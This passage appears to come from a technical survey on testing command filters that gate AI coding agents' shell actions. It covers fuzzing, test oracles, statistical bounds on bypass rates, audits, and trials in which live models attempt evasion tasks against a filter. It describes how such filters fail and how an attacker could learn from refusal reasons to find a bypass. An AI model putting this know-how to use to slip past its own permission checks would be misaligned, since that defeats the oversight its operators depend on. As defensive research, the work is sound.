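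1. Choose an input from a collection and mutate it.
2. Run the program on the new input and record which parts of its code run.
3. Add the input to the collection if it reached code that no earlier input had reached.
4. Report the input if the program did something wrong.

Suppose a filter has separate code for nested quotation marks. Once a mutation produces a command that contains them, the fuzzer keeps that command and mutates it further, so it doesn't have to find the combination again by chance.

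Fuzzing a shell is riskier than fuzzing most programs because a shell runs its input as commands. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) warns that random input can overwrite the shell's own settings, start programs that never finish, or reboot the machine. The tests can also damage their own results. In one of Jing's experiments, two of the 65 test scripts wrote to the log that recorded the outcomes, and one of them erased the 47 entries so far in that run.

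### Valid and invalid shell programs

*ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) describes a fuzzer for shells themselves. Anyone testing a command filter faces the same two problems of producing realistic shell programs and recognizing wrong results.

ShellFuzzer has three generators. One uses a grammar that covers a large part of the POSIX standard and should produce only valid scripts. Another uses a grammar with deliberate errors built in. The remaining one writes valid scripts with nested conditions and then mutates them to break the syntax. For example, a generator might produce the valid loop

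`for f in a b; do echo "$f"; done`

and deleting `do` makes it invalid. Because each generator determines whether its scripts are valid, ShellFuzzer knows in advance how a correct shell should respond. It reports a fault if the shell rejects a valid script or accepts an invalid one. It also uses standard tools that detect memory errors while a script runs.

Felici and colleagues used ShellFuzzer to test mksh, the default shell on Android, in three 12-hour runs that raised 203,460 alerts. Most were repeats, and grouping the alerts by generator, type of failure and error message left 11. To make each one easier to inspect, ShellFuzzer removed parts of the script for as long as the failure persisted, which in one case reduced more than 500 lines to a single assignment. Eight of the 11 alerts were real faults, and the shell's maintainer confirmed seven of them.

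One false alarm came from a mutation that removed most of a condition and left only its closing keyword, `fi`, after the command `echo`. The resulting script is valid because `echo fi` prints "fi". The fault that the maintainer did not accept concerned `shift`, which takes an unsigned number under POSIX. The shell also accepts `-0`, as Unix shells traditionally have, and the maintainer chose to keep that behavior.

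ShellFuzzer leaves out commands that could destroy files, so that its tests do not damage the machine they run on. A permission test cannot leave out such commands, because it has to include actions that the policy prohibits.

### Faults that crash nothing

A tester needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an outcome was correct. Most fuzzing relies on crashes. Qian and colleagues examined 1,068 of the small programs that connect fuzzers to software in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. They found that 63.9% detected bugs only through crashes, and only 18.9% checked whether the software gave correct results.

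A false allow does not cause a crash. The filter returns "allow", the shell runs the command, and both programs finish normally, so a tester who watches only for crashes would count it as a success. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026), in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, point out that this is a case of the oracle problem. Whenever testers check a program's output for a given input, they need some independent reason to believe that the output is right.

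Sahin and colleagues have never come across a web service of the type they test that has its access rules in a formal policy language, so they look for inconsistent decisions instead of checking them against a policy. If a service forbids a user to delete an item but lets the same user overwrite it, the developers have probably forgotten a check. A service that refuses data to a logged-in user but gives it to an anonymous visitor has a clearer fault. Sahin and colleagues accept that the first rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, because an unusual policy might let users overwrite items but not delete them.

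A tester can apply similar reasoning to a command filter. A filter that takes the strictest verdict on the parts of a compound command should satisfy the following rule for any commands s and t:

δ(s `&&` t) is at least as strict as δ(s).

If the filter asks for approval of `s` but allows `s && t` without asking, it is wrong under any policy. Testers call a rule like this, which relates the results of several inputs, a metamorphic relation. Such rules cannot replace a policy, since a filter that approves every command also satisfies this one.

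### ParseGap's oracle

Li's policy describes permitted and prohibited effects, so the oracle can judge a command by what it does. ParseGap tests each command as follows:

1. It gives the command to the product's own checker, without modifying or rewriting the checker, and records the verdict.
2. It runs the same command in Bash, whatever the verdict was. Bash runs in an isolated container without network access, and ParseGap restores the project folder before every run.
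3. It records every program that starts. It also compares the files before and after, both in the project folder and in two places outside it.
4. It checks the recorded effects against the policy.

Li calls a command s active for a policy Π and a state σ if Eff(s, σ) contains at least one effect that Π prohibits. The checker commits a violation, which is a false allow, if

s is active and δ(s) = allow.

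The test determines what should have happened without using the checker's own parser, because otherwise it would repeat any mistake the parser made in interpreting the command.

According to *SmartOracle* (2026), most differential tests flag any difference in output, and people then have to sort through findings that are mostly not bugs worth fixing. ParseGap avoids much of this work because it counts a difference between the two parsers only if the checker approves the command and a prohibited effect follows.

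### Counting only commands that do harm

One of Li's test collections consists of 3,000 mutated commands. When ParseGap ran them, 2,685 had a prohibited effect. The other 315 had none, so approving them is not a false allow. The mutations may have broken their syntax or removed the harmful part.

Including those 315 inactive commands would make the false-allow rate either too low or too high. Suppose a filter approves 100 of the 2,685 active commands and refuses everything else. Its false-allow rate is 3.7%. Dividing by all 3,000 commands would lower this to 3.3%, and adding more commands that do nothing would lower it further. If the filter also approves the 315 inactive commands and the tester counts every approval as a failure, the rate rises to 415 out of 3,000, or 13.8%, even though the filter has made no additional mistakes.

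Li therefore removed the inactive commands from all six attack collections, leaving 4,174 of 4,546. The removed commands also cannot be used to test for false refusals, because many may be nonsense that no agent would propose. Li used separate collections of harmless commands for that test.

Whether a command is active depends on the policy and on the files present. A command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` does nothing in a folder without such files but could be harmful elsewhere. ParseGap also can't detect changes to files outside the places it watches, so its count of false allows is a minimum for the commands tested. Jing similarly compared files before and after each run and found that this method could not properly account for the changes in 3 of 117 runs, because files created during a run are missing from the earlier snapshot.

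### Parsing, utilities and confinement

Li sorts false allows by the point at which the filter's decision and the command's execution diverge:

- **Parsing.** The filter and Bash disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains, and the filter approves the command because of that disagreement.
- **Utility behaviour.** They agree on the commands and words, but the arguments, variable assignments or redirections of an allowed program produce a prohibited effect.
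- **Confinement.** The command has a prohibited effect under the sandbox settings that the filter selects, but not under the settings that the user chose.

A false allow can belong to more than one class. To test for a confinement fault, the tester reruns the command from the same starting state in the user's own sandbox and checks whether the effect disappears. Overly permissive default settings and mistakes in how a product ranks its rules fit none of these classes, so Li counts them separately.

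Across the eight products, Li found false allows in all three classes and traced the failures to 17 root causes, including a rule-ranking mistake and two permissive defaults.

### Linking Cedar's code to its proved model

Cedar's developers have an unusually good test oracle because their Lean model is executable and returns authorization decisions. A fuzzer gives the same policy, data and request to the model and the Rust code. If their decisions differ, at least one is wrong.

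If a generator creates a random policy, data and request separately, the policy will mostly mention users and fields that do not exist, and the test will exercise only error handling. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore generate a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that refer to the data. A second generator also produces conditions with type errors.

Even with this care, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run consisted only of "true" or "false". The developers added a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7%. Code coverage alone would not have exposed this weakness, because tests can run every line of a program without trying the combinations of values that cause errors.

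A faster model allows more tests to run each night. Shah reports in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* that the Lean model took 4 or 5 microseconds per test request, while an earlier model in Dafny, another language for verified programs, took over 3,300. Cedar now runs about 100 million differential tests every night, according to Pant (2026) in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*.

When the two programs disagree, either one may be at fault. In one case, the Rust code accepted network addresses written in a form that the model rejected. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. The two programs also measured string length in different units, and the developers dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

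### Twenty-five bugs or twenty-nine

Shah's poster, an early account of the project, attributes 25 bugs to differential random testing and another 4 to failed proofs. Disselkoen and colleagues later counted 21 from testing and 4 from proofs, or 25 in total. Their figure is more reliable because they list each of the 21 bugs. Cutler and colleagues also mention nearly two dozen bugs from testing, which fits 21 better than 25. The poster probably gives the total for both methods as the number for testing alone.

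Comparing the Rust code with the Lean program found 10 of the 21 bugs. The other 11 came from property-based tests, which generate random inputs in the same way but check the Rust code against a general rule instead of a second program.

| What the test checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean make the same decision | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators agree about a policy | 4 |
| A policy is unchanged after printing and parsing it again | 6 |
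| A policy is unchanged after automatic formatting | 2 |
| A policy that passes validation causes no type error | 3 |
| Random bytes do not crash the parser | 0 |

Because a proof must cover every input, it revealed that the validator could run forever, a bug that random inputs were very unlikely to trigger. No proof could have found the bugs in the Rust parser, because the Lean model leaves the parser out. Tests that printed a policy and parsed it again found six of them.

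Comparing the two programs tests the code that customers run, but it cannot detect a misunderstanding built into both programs. The property-based tests of the validator found their three bugs before the developers had finished the corresponding proof. Testing a theorem before trying to prove it can save weeks of work if the theorem is false.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators never produced or were very unlikely to produce. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the tests did not systematically generate, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the nine was a parser crash, although the test with random bytes had found no bugs.

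### Testing the specification itself

Differential testing can also reveal that a proof uses the wrong specification. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS replaced the engine that decides whether to allow requests to its cloud services, more than a billion times a second. The team wrote a formal specification of the old engine's behaviour, proved 52 statements about the specification and proved that the new engine met it. These proofs could not establish that the specification matched the old engine's actual behaviour, which customers relied on.

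Chakarov and colleagues therefore ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared the answers. They began with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. The comparison exposed unusual cases that the specification had missed. After eight versions, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS put the new one into service in 2024.

The old engine was the right test oracle for a replacement that had to behave identically. But this kind of test is poorly suited to finding the old engine's mistakes, because the new engine has to reproduce them to pass.

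### Presence and absence

A fuzzer can disprove a claim of soundness with a single example, which anyone can check by running the command again. But a million correct verdicts show only that the filter handled those million cases correctly. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Testing can settle a question when the set of cases is small enough to test completely. Li's comparison of how ShellPlan and the installed programs read options covered such a set, so it settled the question for the options and program versions tested. The set of all possible shell commands is unlimited, so it can't be tested completely.

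A run that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Donaldson notes that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends on the fuzzer's quality and on how reliable the program already was, including how much earlier fuzzing had improved it. Li's audits of ShellPlan, which combined fuzzing with reading the code, found eight security faults in one version and six in the next. ShellFuzzer reached at most 37.9% of the branches in mksh, so its results are no evidence about faults in the rest.

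### Breaking the gate on purpose

Mutation testing is a way to judge a set of tests by checking whether they detect deliberately introduced faults. The tester makes a small change to the program, such as removing a rule or reversing a condition, and runs the tests again. The altered program is called a mutant. If any test result changes, the tests have "killed" the mutant; otherwise, it has survived. Mutation in fuzzing alters the input rather than the program.

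Jing's 50 deliberate faults in the gate for typed actions were mutants of this kind, and the tests detected 46 of them (92%). The tests compared the gate's stated reasons as well as its verdicts, because a gate that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason can get a slightly different action wrong. An earlier round of tests compared only verdicts and missed six changes to the reasons. Comparing the reasons too exposed five of them.

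The four survivors are more informative than the score:

- One mutant no longer recognized a particular program as a privileged tool. No test used that program.
- One chose the wrong zone when a path lay inside two nested zones. No test contained a path for which this made a difference.
- One stopped following symbolic links in the paths that an agent declares. No test declared a path containing a link.
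- One ignored the fact that a wildcard had expanded into several file names. Whether the tests detected this depended on which files were in the test folder.

Jing knows which test to add for each of the privileged program, the nested zones and the symbolic links. The wildcard mutant's result, however, depends on which files are in the test folder. Deleting one file changed that result and raised the mutation score to 94%, with the same gate and the same tests. A mutation score therefore needs a record of the files present when it was measured. Ordinary test scores also depend on the state of the folder. When an earlier run had left it damaged, the unchanged gate's score on its fixed table fell from 61 out of 61 to 59, with two false allows.

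A high score also depends on who invents the faults, and in Jing's case the same person wrote the gate, its tests and the faults. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports that 43 tests of a system for governing agents detected all five deliberate faults, with between 2 and 15 tests failing for each. It cautions that five faults are too few to establish that the tests are adequate.

*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers froze a suite of 12 checks for agent software, then asked a critical outside reader to specify ten new mutants (deliberately introduced faults). The reader knew how the system worked and the name of each check, but had not seen the tests. The suite detected five of the ten mutants. Because the reader was looking for weaknesses, this result does not mean that the suite would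 miss half of ordinary programming mistakes.

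## What a finite set of bypass attempts can show

ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 active attack commands that Li gave it. A result like this cannot prove that a filter is sound, but it can put an upper bound on the filter's failure rate if the tester chose the commands in the right way.

### From no failures to a bound

Suppose a filter wrongly approves a proportion p of all attack commands, and a tester draws n of them at random, each independently of the others. The filter refuses any one of them with probability 1 − p, so it refuses all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

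(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The Canadian statistician Hanley published it in 1983 for medical use. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

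For ShellPlan, 3/4,174 is about 0.07%, or one false allow in 1,400 attack commands. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00072)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

So even with ideal sampling, a filter could block all of the more than 4,000 attacks in a test and still let a persistent attacker through about half the time.

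To bring the bound down to one in a million, a tester needs about three million commands without a failure. The main obstacle would be finding that many independent attacks. ShellPlan's static check took a median of 0.035 milliseconds on one of Li's collections of harmless commands, so at that speed it could process three million in about two minutes. Running them all in Bash would take longer.

### What the 95% means

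The 95% describes the method. If the true bypass rate were 0.07% or higher, a tester would see no bypasses in 4,174 attempts at most one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.07%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a judgement, made before the test, of how plausible each possible rate is. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) provides formulas that combine the test results with such a prior and with information about the inputs.

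The choice of prior can matter more than the tests. Suppose someone initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After n clean tests, their average value of p is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.024% for ShellPlan. They still assign zero probability to p being exactly zero, because the prior did.

Suppose someone else starts with even odds that the filter has no faults and, if it does have faults, considers every value of p equally plausible. The same 4,174 tests raise their probability that the filter is faultless to 99.98%. That figure is far too optimistic because it assumes that a faulty filter is as likely to approve about half of all attacks as to approve about one in 10,000. The faults that remain in a carefully built filter are more likely to be rare ones, which 4,174 tests could easily miss.

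### The Wilson interval

Li reports a different bound, the Wilson interval. It contains every p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within z standard deviations of p, where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no failures, p̂ = 0. Squaring both sides and dividing by p leaves

p ≤ z²/(n + z²), or roughly 3.84/n.

This is a little higher than the rule of three, mostly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025 would give about 3.7/n.

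| Result for ShellPlan | Rule of three | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4,174 attack commands | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| 0 of 348 commands from recorded sessions, after an exclusion | 0.86% | 1.09% |
| 0 of 250 attack runs with live agents | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 0 of 90 attack runs with live agents | 3.3% | 4.1% |

Many textbooks give the Wald interval, which uses p̂ in place of p under the square root. With no failures, its width is zero, so it would put the false-allow rate at exactly 0% after a single test. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Wald interval behaves erratically more often than statisticians had realized, and they recommend Wilson's interval for small samples.

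Both 3/n and 3.84/n assume that the tests are independent random draws from the attacks the filter will face, and that assumption matters much more than the choice between them.

### What the 4,174 commands represent

Li's attack commands come from six collections. The last column solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for each collection separately.

| Collection | Commands | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated commands | 2,685 | 0.11% |
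| Commands built from attack templates | 968 | 0.31% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 0.74% |
| Harm through a program's arguments | 55 | 5.3% |
| Attacks from published security advisories | 33 | 8.7% |
| Changes to files in the workspace | 28 | 10% |

Nobody knows how often attackers would use each kind of command, and the collections do not estimate it. Nearly two thirds of the total are mutated commands because a program can generate them easily. The pooled bound of 0.07% therefore applies to a hypothetical attacker who mixes the six kinds in Li's proportions.

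The mix of test cases can hide a serious weakness. If a filter failed 32 of the 55 argument cases, as an early prototype of ShellPlan did, and refused everything else, its failure rate across all cases would be only 0.8%. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use only that kind of command and succeed more than half the time.

Many of the commands are also variants of each other. Suppose the cases come in groups of m that always succeed or fail together. The tester then has only n/m independent tests, and the bound rises to

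p ≈ 3m/n.

If the 4,174 commands tested only 100 independent mechanisms, the bound would be about 3% instead of 0.07%. Li's results for production filters suggest that commands often share a mechanism. In one product, a single rule-ranking mistake caused about 440 false allows across two collections. There may also be fewer than 4,174 distinct commands, because Li counted each collection separately and didn't remove duplicates between them.

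The result is weaker still because the designer knew the tests. Li added specifications for each utility partly because of the prototype's 32 failures. The final score of 0 out of 55 confirms that the specifications fixed those failures, but it is weaker evidence about argument attacks Li had not seen. Commands that played no part in the design are more informative. ShellPlan admitted none of 8 held-out active commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse standard programs, and none of 207 commands from rounds of attacks by several language models. On their own, these results give upper bounds of 31% and 1.4% on the bypass rate.

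Finally, the formula treats p as the same for every attempt, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and choose the next command accordingly. ShellPlan gives a reason whenever it escalates, which helps an honest agent rewrite its command and may also help a dishonest one. Li plans to release the program, and anyone with a copy can test attacks privately before using one. Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can repeat it with a success rate close to 100%.

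### Live agents

Trials with live agents include some of this adaptation, because a model can try again after a refusal. In Li's main trial, ten models each attempted nine attack tasks, for a total of 90 runs. ShellPlan blocked attacks in 71 of the runs, so the other 19 provide little evidence about it.

The Wilson limit of 4.1% assumes that the 90 runs are independent, but they cover only nine different tasks. If a weakness in the filter would affect a task the same way whichever model attempted it, the effective sample size is closer to 9, and the bound is 28%.

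Li's larger trial used 25 tasks from five families of evasion, again with ten models. With ShellPlan, the agents attempted the attack in 208 of the 250 runs, with 617 shell calls in total, and none succeeded. Without a filter, 146 runs succeeded. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the upper bound on the success rate from 1.2% to 11%. The comparison between filters is slightly less direct in this trial because Li ran ShellPlan and the other filters in separate batches on two machines. The results for one production filter show the grouping problem again, since all 39 runs in which attacks succeeded against it involved the same class of failure.

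The attacking runs also involved little persistence, averaging about three shell calls each. The models had a fixed number of turns to complete a task, whereas an attacker with a copy of the filter can keep looking for a bypass for as long as it takes.

### Commands from ordinary work

Agents proposed the 348 commands from recorded sessions while fixing real software bugs, so this test measures how often ShellPlan approves a prohibited effect in ordinary work, without an attacker.

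The count of zero violations excludes five commands that refreshed Git's index. Including them gives a rate of 5 in 348, with a Wilson interval from 0.6% to 3.3%. Li fixed the test plan, including both ways of counting, before running any of the recorded sessions, so the exclusion was not a response to the results. The refreshes do count as violations under a policy that prohibits any change to the disk.

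Replaying old sessions introduces another uncertainty. If a replayed command produces a different result from the original, later commands run in a state the agent never faced. Li therefore repeated the count using only the steps before the first difference. Depending on how strictly Li defined a difference, this left 319, 78 or 58 commands. There were still no violations, but the upper limit rose to 1.19%, 4.69% and 6.21%, respectively.

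A clean result on ordinary commands is weak evidence that a filter stops attacks. One production filter also had no violations among the 185 commands it admitted, after the same exclusion, yet it allowed 9 of the 55 attacks that work through a program's arguments. Ordinary agents rarely use those arguments in harmful ways, so a sample of their commands seldom tests how the filter handles such use.

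### Three audits of ShellPlan

In an audit, people look for faults with full knowledge of the program. Li audited three successive versions of ShellPlan. The first audit found 15 root causes, of which 8 affected security, and the second found 18, of which 6 did. In the third, Li tried 43 new attacks on the final version. Of these, 21 were active, and none succeeded under the read-only policy.

The third audit revealed one remaining security fault, ShellPlan's failure to recognize one form of Git directory. The fault matters only if the policy lets the agent write in the workspace. In a follow-up test of 52 commands, Bash ran code planted in such a directory 20 times and ShellPlan never did. Li therefore found no way to use the unauthorized write to run a program, though the write itself still breaks the policy.

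The faults Li names from the first two audits all involve the file system or Git, and none involves misreading shell syntax. Of the 4,174 attack commands, only 28 belong to the collection about files in the workspace. An auditor reading the code can concentrate on such an area, which a generator of random commands may hardly test. But Li reports scores on the collections only for the final version, apart from the prototype's result on the argument cases, so the published results do not show whether the collections would have caught the 14 earlier security faults.

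Three numbers, 8, 6 and 1, are too few to establish a trend towards zero, and they depend on how long and how skilfully somebody looked. The six faults in the second version could be old ones that the first audit missed or new ones that came with the repairs. The rule of three would give a bound of about 13% for the 21 active attacks in the last audit, but it doesn't apply because the attacks aren't a random sample. An auditor chooses each one because it seems likely to work. The 21 attacks are probably better evidence than 21 more mutated commands, but nobody can calculate how much better.

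Every repair changes the program, so strictly speaking the earlier test results don't apply to the new version. Developers therefore collect the attacks that have succeeded into a regression suite and run it on every later version. This prevents old faults from returning unnoticed, but the suite becomes less representative of new attacks as the program improves.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not yet found

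The rule of three uses only the number of tests and the fact that none failed. A fuzzer records more, such as which parts of the program each input reached. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) uses these records to estimate what he calls the residual risk, the chance that the next input will reveal a fault.

He borrows his method from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can estimate how many from the rare species in the catch. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to its species. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs, the estimated probability that the next input belongs to a new species is

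U ≈ f₁/n.

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German naval codes. We can see why it works by removing one of the n inputs and treating it as the next one. It counts as a discovery only if no other input belongs to the same species, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimator on a simplified version of Turing's problem. Each message uses one of 17,576 three-letter keys, and some keys are much more common than others. After 2,000 simulated messages, 1,009 different keys had appeared, 802 of them only once. The estimated chance of a new key was therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that was not among the 1,009.

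The same calculation works for a command filter. Suppose a fuzzer sends a filter one million random commands, and 40 paths through the filter's code occur only once. The chance that the next command takes a new path is then about 40 in a million.

This figure also limits the chance of a false allow. Suppose the commands on each path are split into two species, those that cause a false allow and those that don't. If the fuzzer has found no false allow, every species that causes one is still undiscovered, so the chance of finding one next can't exceed the chance of finding any new species. This argument requires an oracle that recognizes false allows. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes could miss thousands of them, and the estimate could still be low.

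### How loose the estimates are

An upper limit can be correct and still be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025) identify one reason in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. When testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, a single unusual input can reach many new pieces at once. In their example, the 100th input enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. This raises the Good–Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

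Their estimator instead counts the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached, then divides that count by n. In the example, the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the estimator's median error was one fifth of Good–Turing's.

Such differences affect when testers stop. For the database program SQLite, Lee and Böhme found that the chance of a discovery fell below one in 10,000 after 328 minutes. Their estimate fell below that threshold after 348 minutes on average, while the Good–Turing estimate was still above it after 24 hours.

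They also tested four programs with known bugs, where they could measure the residual risk directly. Their estimator's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true risk, because most new paths through a program contain no bug. The Good–Turing estimator's average error was larger, between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk. Such an estimate can justify stopping a test, but a high estimate does not mean that the program is dangerous.

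### When the fuzzer learns as it goes

All these estimates assume that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Purely random fuzzing satisfies this assumption, but greybox fuzzing violates it because it keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. Each discovery changes the inputs that come next and makes neighbouring code easier to reach.

Statisticians call the resulting error adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that the chance of finding a particular fault grows during such a test. An estimator that assumes a constant chance therefore substantially underestimates the risk. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the test might have to run for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches that level.

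Researchers have only partly solved this problem. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing in 24-hour tests of eight programs. One estimator's results were typically too low by a factor of about 2,600. Another's were too high by a factor of about 70, and those from Lee and Böhme's own estimator were too high by a factor of about 33. Overestimates waste computing time, but an underestimate can lead someone to release a faulty program.

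A possible remedy is to wait until the fuzzer has little left to learn. Some researchers suggest that this point comes when the fuzzer has reached as many pieces of code exactly once as exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, published a plan to test this idea. They will fuzz the same programs with and without feedback and check whether the estimates agree at that point. They will also use artificial programs for which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach.

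Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs from the fuzzer used in the test. If the fuzzer's grammar contains no loops, it will never test how a filter handles them, and the estimate will not include that risk. The same limit applies to very large test runs. If Cedar's 100 million nightly comparisons all agreed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 disagreements per 100 million generated requests, with 95% confidence. Yet three of the nine bugs that Cedar's tests missed needed inputs that the generators never or almost never produced.

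### Testing every case

Testing every case eliminates sampling error. Li did this when comparing how ShellPlan and the installed programs read 1,213 options, so there is no need to estimate a bound with the rule of three, which would give 0.25%.

The result covers only the attempts in the set. Li left out 37 options that make a program exit early, and a new release of a program could add or change options.

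Li also tested each of the 85 Git settings that ShellPlan permits in a repository once with each of nine Git subcommands. None of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. The check covered every combination of those settings and subcommands, but it could not cover every value a setting might have, or two settings that cause harm only together.

A proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, as ShellPlan's theorems do for commands, but only under stated assumptions. The table below compares proofs with the kinds of testing.

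| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | A fixed list of commands | The oracle judges each command correctly | This version refuses the listed attacks |
| Fuzzer | Commands its generator can produce, weighted by how often it produces them | Independent draws, or a sound correction for adaptive search, and an oracle that recognizes false allows | False allows are rare among commands from this generator |
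| Adaptive audit | Whatever the auditors think of trying | The auditors have enough skill, time and access to the code | These people found nothing with this much effort, and no failure rate follows |
| Exhaustive check | Every member of a finite set | The set is complete, and users run the versions tested | The set contains no exceptions |
| Proof | Every command and every state of the computer that meet the stated conditions | The assumptions hold, and the program matches the model | The failures that the theorem excludes cannot occur |

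## Where the proofs' assumptions fail

Every proof about an agent's permissions has the form "if assumptions A hold, no prohibited action gets through". If any of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the agent on the developer's computer. An assumption can fail because the policy omits something, because a tool does more than described, or because some actions never reach the checker.

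### Turning prose into rules

A proof assumes that its policy is correct, but most policies are first written in prose. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public projects. In 90% of the projects, the instructions included rules about order, such as running the tests before committing code. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules. Translating such rules into a form a program can check can introduce errors that a later proof will not reveal.

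Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did the translation by hand. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Running four short checks before each change to the database raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Almost all of the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another of the four was right only 5% of the time. Both checks were deterministic, so the second made the same mistake consistently.

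*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the translation of policies into rules. Its compiler splits a policy into clauses, has a language model translate each clause into rules five times, and keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. Each rule names tools and a condition from a fixed vocabulary, and blocks those tools either while the condition holds or until it is met.

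The model's rules often could not work. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", it produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. No conversation could have got past that rule. NOMOS finds such faults with simple operations on sets. Let T be the tools that a rule blocks until its condition holds, and E the tools that can make the condition true. NOMOS replaces T with

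T \ E,

the tools in T that are not in E, so the lookup tools stay available. If the company has none of the tools in E, the condition can never become true, and NOMOS rejects the rule.

These and similar checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. Because the checks examine one rule at a time, two rules that each pass can still block each other's enabling tools.

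A rule can pass every check and still misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead wrote a rule that banned payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate, and the rule passed every check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations in which an unrestricted agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

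With the compiled rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured these rates with a second, handwritten set of rules, so the results depend on what those rules cover. The retailer's rate with the compiled rules was originally measured at 3.3%. An audit then found that the handwritten rules did not properly cover two clauses, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself. Adding them raised the measured rate to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. The compiled rules did not cover those clauses either, and violations of them accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

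Two translations can also share a mistake. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin on them. The compiled and handwritten rules both blocked these upgrades, so comparing the two sets could not expose the mistake. A language model used as a third judge classified some of the refused actions as allowed, and checking those cases against the conversations revealed the mistake.

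### Proofs about a model's reading

FAVA uses a solver for the final decision but a language model to prepare the question. The model reads the task and lists the data involved, the proposed actions, any obligations and the destinations. Ordinary code turns this list into a graph whose arrows show how data flows. For every step v in the graph, the solver can then enforce a rule such as

¬(secret(v) ∧ sends(v)),

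meaning that no step both holds secret data and sends something over the network. An order rule becomes an implication: if v commits code, an earlier step must have recorded that the tests passed.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that the solver's verdict is sound for the graph, but they make clear that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the graph itself is correct. If the model fails to mark a file as secret, the solver can't detect violations that depend on that label. In one test, the model missed a project's rules about testing and exports, and FAVA allowed an action that those rules prohibited.

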